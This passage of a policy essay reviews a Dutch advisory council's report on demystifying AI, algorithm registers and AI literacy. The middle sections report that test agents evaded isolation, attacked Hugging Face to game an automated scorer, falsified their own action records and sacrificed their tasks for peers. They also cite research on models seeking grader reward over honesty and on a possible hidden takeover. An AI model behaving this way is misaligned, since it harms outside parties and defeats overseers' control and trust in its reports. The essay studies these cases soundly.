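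It then described a danger it did take seriously, namely machines that are very good at pursuing badly chosen goals. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a highly intelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible wipes out humanity so that it can turn all available matter into paperclips undisturbed. Russell's present-day example is a social media algorithm that maximises clicks, which may learn to make its users more extreme because people with extreme views are easier to predict.

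The council's division of the subject was sensible, but the two halves have more in common than it allowed. The paperclip machine is as speculative as a malign robot and requires at least as much intelligence, so the objection about AGI applies equally to it. Pinker's argument only rules out machines that want power simply because they are intelligent, whereas the paperclip machine kills people because they might get in its way. Almost any ambitious goal gives a system some reason to gather resources and avoid being stopped, so a machine could behave as though it wanted power without any of the feelings that Pinker and LeCun had in mind.

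### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the reports is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the work of three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

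The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, they attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment.

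The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. OpenAI had never put such a check in place. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified entries. All the cases that METR saw were small in scale, and the stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not people.

Most of this supports the council's warning about goals. The agents were after a good score, much as Midas was after gold, and they did serious damage on the way. METR did not report that they hated people or planned to rule them. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, makes the same distinction as the council. He wrote in 2024 that a catastrophe was much more likely to come from a failure of alignment, the effort to give AI the goals that people intend,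 than from the malignant machines of science fiction. He now thinks this prediction is in some sense coming true.

But the council also wrote that dangerous AI systems are technically no different from chess computers, which calculate moves to win. This comparison no longer works. A chess program does not knowingly break rules or lose its own game on purpose to help another program. Some of the agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and METR found that they had a general inclination to help their "peers". The incident also refutes the objection that machines must reach AGI before they can turn against people's interests. These agents had just failed to solve their assigned tasks, yet they organised an attack that lasted for days.

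Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew more alarming conclusions in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks they could then influence the training of their successors. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have. A reader of the essay suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator all help a system that is trying very hard to finish its task. That reading is closer to the council's, but not much more reassuring. Cotra's forecast depends on a further jump in how ambitious and deceptive agents are, and one incident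 cannot show how likely that is.

### Goals that nobody chose

The council wrote about goals that people build into machines, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to cheat or to make sacrifices for one another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) partly explains where such tendencies come from. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its output, instead of doing what its developers want.

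A model that aims to please the grader is difficult to distinguish from one that shares the developers' aims, because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded and compared their behavior. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to get the work done. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished work, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

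So Pinker was right that intelligence does not supply a goal, but training can, and the goal may not be the one the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in a second OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, where the average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests. They showed the tendency growing during training only for o3, and only on some tasks, and safety training might reduce it. They also point out that a model may seek its grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. Their method cannot distinguish these motives. The second would be rather close to what the council called malign, even if no emotion were involved.

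METR did not investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour in the attack on Hugging Face, so the same explanation may not apply there. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine this, and that it has documented dozens of other cases in which agents at major AI companies acted against their developers' intentions.

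On this evidence, the council was right to reject the idea of a malicious robot and to warn about AI systems' goals, but it wrongly assumed that people would specify those goals. A government that accepts the council's version will ask developers what they told their systems to do. It also needs to ask what goals the systems learned, which the developers may not know.

### Does talk of AGI distract?

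The argument about distraction does not depend on any of these results, and many people still make it. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) makes a similar case. It argues that people wrongly attribute human desires and a drive for self-preservation to machines, and that superior calculation would not give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. It also argues that the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws money and attention away from the tangible risks of particular applications, and that the fear it creates encourages overregulation and central control of the digital economy.

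Others direct the criticism at industry. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says the promise of transformative effects is central to the companies' pitch to investors. Tech Policy Press complains that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research and distracts from clearer goals that researchers and policymakers could reach sooner. In the survey of AI researchers, 77% prioritised systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI.

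The point about institutions is a good one, because a machine that can prove a theorem still needs electricity, money and people who will do as it asks. But the distraction argument assumes that one can tell in advance which risks are real and which are speculative, and the Hugging Face attack shows how quickly a speculative risk can become real. In 2021, a story about hundreds of AI agents secretly working together to break into a company would have counted as speculation. Studying speculative risks also need not take attention away from current ones. Research into why agents deceive their graders, for example, is useful for the systems that companies sell today.

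The opposite complaint is that the word "myth" may have delayed preparation, because an official who reads that human-level AI is a myth has little reason to plan for it. This is plausible, since a list of myths reaches more people than the qualifications beneath it. It would be unfair to blame the full text, though, because the council told officials there to take the goal of human-level AI very seriously.

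Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan avoid much of this quarrel in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They regard advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of model progress. They want institutions to reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute a year earlier. That paper compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of it.

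This is close to the council's idea of a system technology, and it suggests that the council's broader programme could still make sense even if its forecast is wrong. If organisations take decades to adapt, a society has to do much the same work whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2059. Kapoor and colleagues can say this without calling AGI a myth. They treat whether AI will speed up its own development as a question that requires evidence.

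### Unpredictable technology, unrealistic forecasts

The WRR's own theory also gave it a reason to be less confident that human-level AI was far off. It held that AI will change society in "unpredictable ways", which is why it wanted the government to prepare for a process instead of a particular outcome.

One way to reconcile the two is to note that the council's historical examples mostly concern the uses people find for a technology, whereas AGI is a question of what engineers can build. Engineers sometimes know their limits well. Physicists, for example, can calculate the maximum efficiency of a steam engine without knowing where the railways will go. But in 2021 nobody had a comparable theory of AI showing which abilities a larger model could or could not acquire. The council relied instead on a record of failed predictions, such as experts' repeated claims since 2012 that self-driving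 cars were a few years away.

A record like that is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but a much weaker reason to believe that the event is distant, since people who do not know when something will happen cannot know that it will happen late. The council could have defended the claim that the arguments for "soon" were bad. The AI gap supports that claim because it describes mistakes in reasoning. Inferring from a quiz that Watson could advise cancer patients was a mistake, whatever later machines turned out to do. With the date left open, Russell's advice to take the goal seriously would have meant preparing for both an early and a late arrival.

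## What was the government asked to do, and what did it do?

The Dutch government both uses and regulates AI, so its conduct affects what people think of the technology. The council therefore addressed both its recommendations on demystification to the government. The cabinet accepted them in 2022 and mostly pointed to work already under way. Its largest promise was a public register of government algorithms, with registration eventually required by law. The register has grown quickly, but in 2025 the government postponed the legal requirement.

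### Two reflexes

The council thought that officials tended to react to a new technology in one of two unproductive ways. One was technosolutionism, and its example was the contact-tracing app that the government announced early in the coronavirus pandemic as an important part of its response. According to the WRR, the announcement stifled discussion of what the app would contribute, and of whether doctors and community health services would have preferred something non-technical. The people involved underestimated how long development would take. No entrant in a competition to build the app met the conditions, which disappointed the app's backers and confirmed the sceptics' doubts.

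The council calls the opposite reaction the technophobic reflex, in which a government retreats from a technology after failures or bans. It had in mind the childcare benefits scandal and the court's ban on SyRI (System Risk Indicator). A coalition of civil society groups, a trade union and two writers had brought the case against SyRI. According to *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021), the judge found that its use conflicted with both international human rights standards and Dutch law. The state had disclosed little about how the system worked. The council says that after these affairs the government became more hesitant about algorithms, particularly AI, and missed opportunities to improve its work.

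"Reflex" is a loaded word. A government that stops using a system because a court has forbidden it is obeying the law. The criticism holds only if the hesitation spread to uses that nobody had good reason to oppose. That may have happened in 2021, but there is little sign of it later. The benefits agency began using a new algorithm in 2022. The NPD, a network of public service agencies, called automated risk selection "essential" for its members, while asking for care in its use, in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026). Cath and Jansen, who did fieldwork in the Netherlands, had already described a "just do it" culture among public bodies in 2021, nearly the reverse of the council's diagnosis.

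### The two recommendations

The first recommendation was to make learning about AI an explicit goal of the government's work. The council wanted small projects that officials evaluate quickly and enlarge once they have learned enough, whereas governments commonly give large IT projects big budgets and fixed delivery dates. It also asked for staff who can talk to technicians on equal terms, proper archives of what AI systems produce, and contracts that give the government access to its suppliers' data and algorithms.

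The difficult part of the council's request was that agencies should be able to experiment without immediately having to answer for every error in parliament, provided that public values did not suffer. This was a bold request so soon after the benefits scandal, in which political accountability had come too late. The proviso is therefore the main safeguard. Read strictly, it allows only mistakes that officials can notice and reverse before anyone loses money or rights. For example, a city could accept a chatbot getting library opening hours wrong while it learns to use the technology, but not a false accusation of fraud.

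The second recommendation was to promote AI literacy among the general public, beginning with algorithm registers. The council modelled the term on "media literacy" and used it to mean the ability to put news about AI in perspective. It thought this required practical skills as well as knowledge. It criticised the government's 2019 action plan for confining education to classrooms and workplaces, and asked for particular attention to citizens who have trouble looking after their own interests. It also proposed a website, like the existing ones for home buyers, for people who want to use AI or have to deal with it.

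The cabinet responded in 2022, when it still expected work on new school goals to start that year. It answered the council's seven concrete actions as follows.

| What the council asked for | What the cabinet answered |
|---|---|
| Build knowledge and capacity, and prevent dependency | Agreed; cited its IT strategy of September 2021, its training academy and the Dutch AI Coalition |
| Start with small projects and scale up | Agreed; cited an existing innovation budget and small trial projects |
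| Allow mistakes and evaluate in short cycles | Agreed that learning from mistakes matters; announced nothing new |
| Set up a register, start a conversation about AI use and evaluate periodically | Promised a register and eventually a legal duty; had no plan for the conversation |
| Examine critically how government shapes images of AI | Acknowledged its role; gave an example of publicity for medical AI |
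| Favour beneficial uses and draw attention to them | Gave the same example; cited trial projects on urgent social problems |
| Contribute to public information and education | Cited the National AI Course and a travelling "AI Parade"; promised school goals, annual monitoring and €2 million a year |

### What was new in the response?

Very little of this began with the council's report. The IT strategy came out two months earlier. The National AI Course, which teaches people what AI is and how it works, already existed, and the council had recommended it as a good example. The cabinet admitted in a footnote that a shortage of specialists would prevent it from catching up quickly.

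The coalition agreement provided the €2 million a year for 2022 to 2026, or roughly eleven cents per inhabitant each year. The money was for digital knowledge and skills in general, so that everyone could think critically about the pros and cons of AI and take part in digital society. In the same response, the cabinet mentioned a €21.3 million grant for a single research project on the algorithmic society.

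The cabinet promised to include digital literacy in the revised core goals for schools, the official statement of what pupils should learn. At the time, the law set no core goals for the subject. The addition was part of a general curriculum revision, so it would be hard to credit the council with it.

European law also took up AI literacy, but for people who work with AI, whereas the council wanted everyone to understand it. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to drop this duty and instead have the Commission and the member states encourage organisations to provide AI literacy training.

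The register has the longest history of all. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in September 2020. On 19 January 2021, prompted by the inquiry into the benefits scandal, the Dutch parliament adopted a motion for a national register. The government said in June that it would investigate the idea and in September that a register was an ambition for all ministries. The council's report followed in November. When the cabinet promised a legal duty, its footnote cited parliamentary papers, including the January motion. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the interior ministry, later credited the same motion with helping to create the register. The council probably gave the plan some authority and an additional purpose. Parliament had wanted to keep track of what the government was doing, and the council also hoped the register would teach citizens what AI is.

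### From promise to register

The ministry dates the launch of the Algorithm Register to early 2022, although the cabinet was still promising to set up a register in its response that year. The register held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, and 513 organisations had joined by June, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

Some entries in the Algorithm Register describe quite ordinary systems. In one, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree, built from a set of business rules, that helps it choose which new care providers to look at first. An entry like this usefully demystifies the system, though it teaches readers more about administration than about AI.

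One can tell little about coverage from the number of entries without knowing how many are missing. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported this for the Tax Administration, which had 84 "impactful" algorithms, the category below high-risk AI. At that point it had dealt with 39 of them and published 35 descriptions. It planned to publish the rest in 2025, and the benefits agency would follow in 2026.

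In August 2025, after a report by the data protection authority, the Dutch government conceded that more work was needed (Nederlandse overheid, 2025). But on 9 September the state secretary for the interior, Eddie van Marum, told parliament that it was "(nog) niet" (not yet) the right time for a legal duty. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms, the Algoritmekader, into a standard that independent auditors could apply. Public bodies would then account for the results, first to elected councils and then to regulators.

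A year later, the central government's audit service published two studies for the interior ministry that cast doubt on this alternative. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports on both. In the first, the auditors visited eight national organisations and found that six had been largely unaware of the guidance. Staff who build and manage algorithms thought it too complex. The cabinet had announced this guidance in its response to the council and promised to test whether officials could work with it.

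Only two of the algorithms in that study had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. This also makes the council's first recommendation less likely to work, because an organisation that doesn't measure whether an algorithm achieves its purpose cannot learn much from a short evaluation cycle, even if it has room to make mistakes.

For the second study, the auditors read 37 register entries from ten organisations. The administrative fields were nearly always in order, but the substantive ones usually did not follow the publication standard. Under "considerations", where organisations should weigh the pros and cons, they listed almost only advantages. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and a third of the entries were not understandable to outsiders. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two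 called this a blind spot. Gemeente.nu, a trade publication for local government, told municipalities to take note because they often use suppliers' software.

In October 2025, before these audits came out, the government set itself a narrower deadline. It told parliament that central government would register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), though organisations may withhold selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. Parliament had also asked the government to tell citizens individually whenever automated risk selection had contributed to a decision about them. The government is waiting for a study before it decides. Such a notice would be more useful to the person concerned than a register entry, since people seldom search a register for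 a system they do not know has selected them.

### Does a register make anyone accountable?

Cath and Jansen raised most of these problems before the council published its report. They were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki for presenting AI as an ordinary public utility. The two registers then had eight entries in total, on subjects such as parking control, complaints about public space and illegal holiday rentals. Registration was voluntary, and neither register covered welfare or policing, where algorithms had done the most harm. Even the parking entry covered only some of the scanning vehicles in Amsterdam, because commercial companies also operated them.

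In 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage, one of them for a system that monitored crowds during the pandemic. Cath and Jansen could not find out why. A few months later, the council still listed crowd monitoring among the register's contents.

They mainly argue that transparency does not by itself produce accountability. Somebody has to read the information, understand it and be able to force a change, and this work usually falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists. A limited register may even do harm by creating an impression of control, which they call "ethics theater". They also object to the idea that a register should calm people's fears. They write that the Dutch digital rights groups and political parties that criticise government algorithms "do not fear a fictitious Terminator, they fear the factual State". If much of the public shares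 that fear, then much of the unease the council hoped to correct was not a misconception.

The national register has addressed some of these criticisms. It includes the Tax Administration and is moving towards including the risk-selection systems that Cath and Jansen thought cities would be unlikely to publish. Their argument about accountability has held up better, as the public learned of problems with one algorithm from auditors and journalists rather than from the register. In December 2026 *de Volkskrant* revealed that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm with serious flaws, as summarised in Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). The algorithm looks for parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that a personal adviser can help them in time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help,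 and the algorithm had identified most of them. But the Court of Audit found in 2025 that colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes.

Making a point close to Cath and Jansen's, the council had written that a register adds real value only if it also encourages conversation between the people who use an algorithm and the people it affects. Success would depend on the quality of the information, society's capacity to use it, and what officials did about the problems that came to light. The audit shows that the information often falls short. As for the conversation, the interior ministry observed in 2025 that the register, though primarily meant for citizens, was increasingly serving public bodies, regulators and researchers. The Rathenau Instituut has a statutory task to stimulate public debate about technology. In its *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een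 knuffel?'* (2026), it found that a broad discussion of emerging digital technology was hardly taking place.

The council and its critics still disagree about what the conversation should cover. Cath and Jansen want it to start with whether a city needs AI at all. Van Rooij later put the same question to the universities, and Logtenberg put it to the government. A register is badly suited to raising this question because most organisations fill in an entry after they have already decided to use AI.

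### Correcting images and advertising merits

The council asked the government to respond critically both to people with inflated hopes for AI and to people who see only risks. Somewhat in tension with this, it also asked the government to publicise the merits of AI that helps with problems such as climate change and inequality.

In its response, the cabinet largely merged the two. It had been asked to examine critically its own part in shaping images of AI. It agreed that this part was important and gave the example of showing AI's added value through doctors and patients who talked about their experiences with a medical application. These stories may well be true, but a government that mostly tells success stories will leave people with too favourable a picture. The one-sided "considerations" in the register suggest that officials do this even without a campaign. The justice ministry (Ministerie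 van Justitie en Veiligheid) gives greater public trust in its work as one reason for publishing its algorithms, but an honest entry about a poor system ought to reduce trust in it.

The government also has a greater interest than before in presenting AI favourably. In October 2026 it announced a reorganisation of central government in which technology plays a large part, and *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the cabinet was counting on AI for substantial staff cuts. Having budgeted for those savings, the cabinet is not well placed to tell the public that expectations of AI are too high.

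Names pose the same difficulty, because a friendly name can mislead people as much as a frightening one. The council warned against ominous names such as "Black Box", SyRI's original name. The benefits agency calls its algorithm for finding parents at risk of debt "Persoonlijk begeleiden", or personal guidance. That name describes the help parents receive, but not the selection that comes first or who could read the notes.

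A government can still publicize AI that works. It could publish the failures and costs alongside the benefits, and leave the assessment to people who did not build or buy the system. The interior ministry commissioned the audit that exposed the weaknesses of its own register, so a government can evidently pay for criticism of itself. The benefits agency could make a good case for its algorithm by reporting how many parents it had helped, what the Court of Audit found and what the agency has changed since.

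### What citizens say

The Dutch survey that the council cited found mostly mixed feelings about AI. More recent evidence comes from citizen dialogues that the Rathenau Instituut is holding between 2025 and 2027. The interior ministry funds the programme, which pays particular attention to minors, the elderly, patients and people with low literacy, according to EPTA's *Multi-year dialogue programme on the digital society*. The project leader, Willemine Willems, described much "ongemak en weerstand" (discomfort and resistance) in an interview, *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Van Trigt, 2026).

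In Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?", 2026), participants discussed machines that take part in human relationships. They were open to some uses, but digital friends and partners made them uneasy, and they wondered whether people would learn social skills better from a human than from a computer. They would accept chatbots as therapists if patients used them temporarily and under professional supervision, and if developers followed proven therapeutic guidelines. They also wanted a right to "digital mortality", so that nobody could recreate them after death against their wishes.

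These two sources can't show a trend, because one is a survey about AI in general and the other records what people said after discussing particular applications in a group that gave extra weight to vulnerable citizens. Even repeating the same survey would show only how people's attitudes had changed, not whether they understood AI better. Someone who learns how the benefits agency used AI may understand it better but have less confidence in it, while someone who watches a cheerful film about hospitals may become more confident without learning much. The participants' conditions for therapy chatbots do not depend on any false belief about what such programs can do, so more information would not necessarily change them.

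To measure understanding, researchers would have to ask people what a given system does, what it gets wrong and what they can do about a decision, and then check the answers. In 2022 the cabinet promised annual monitoring that would cover knowledge of technology as well as digital skills and media literacy. This comes closer to measuring understanding than any question about hopes and fears.
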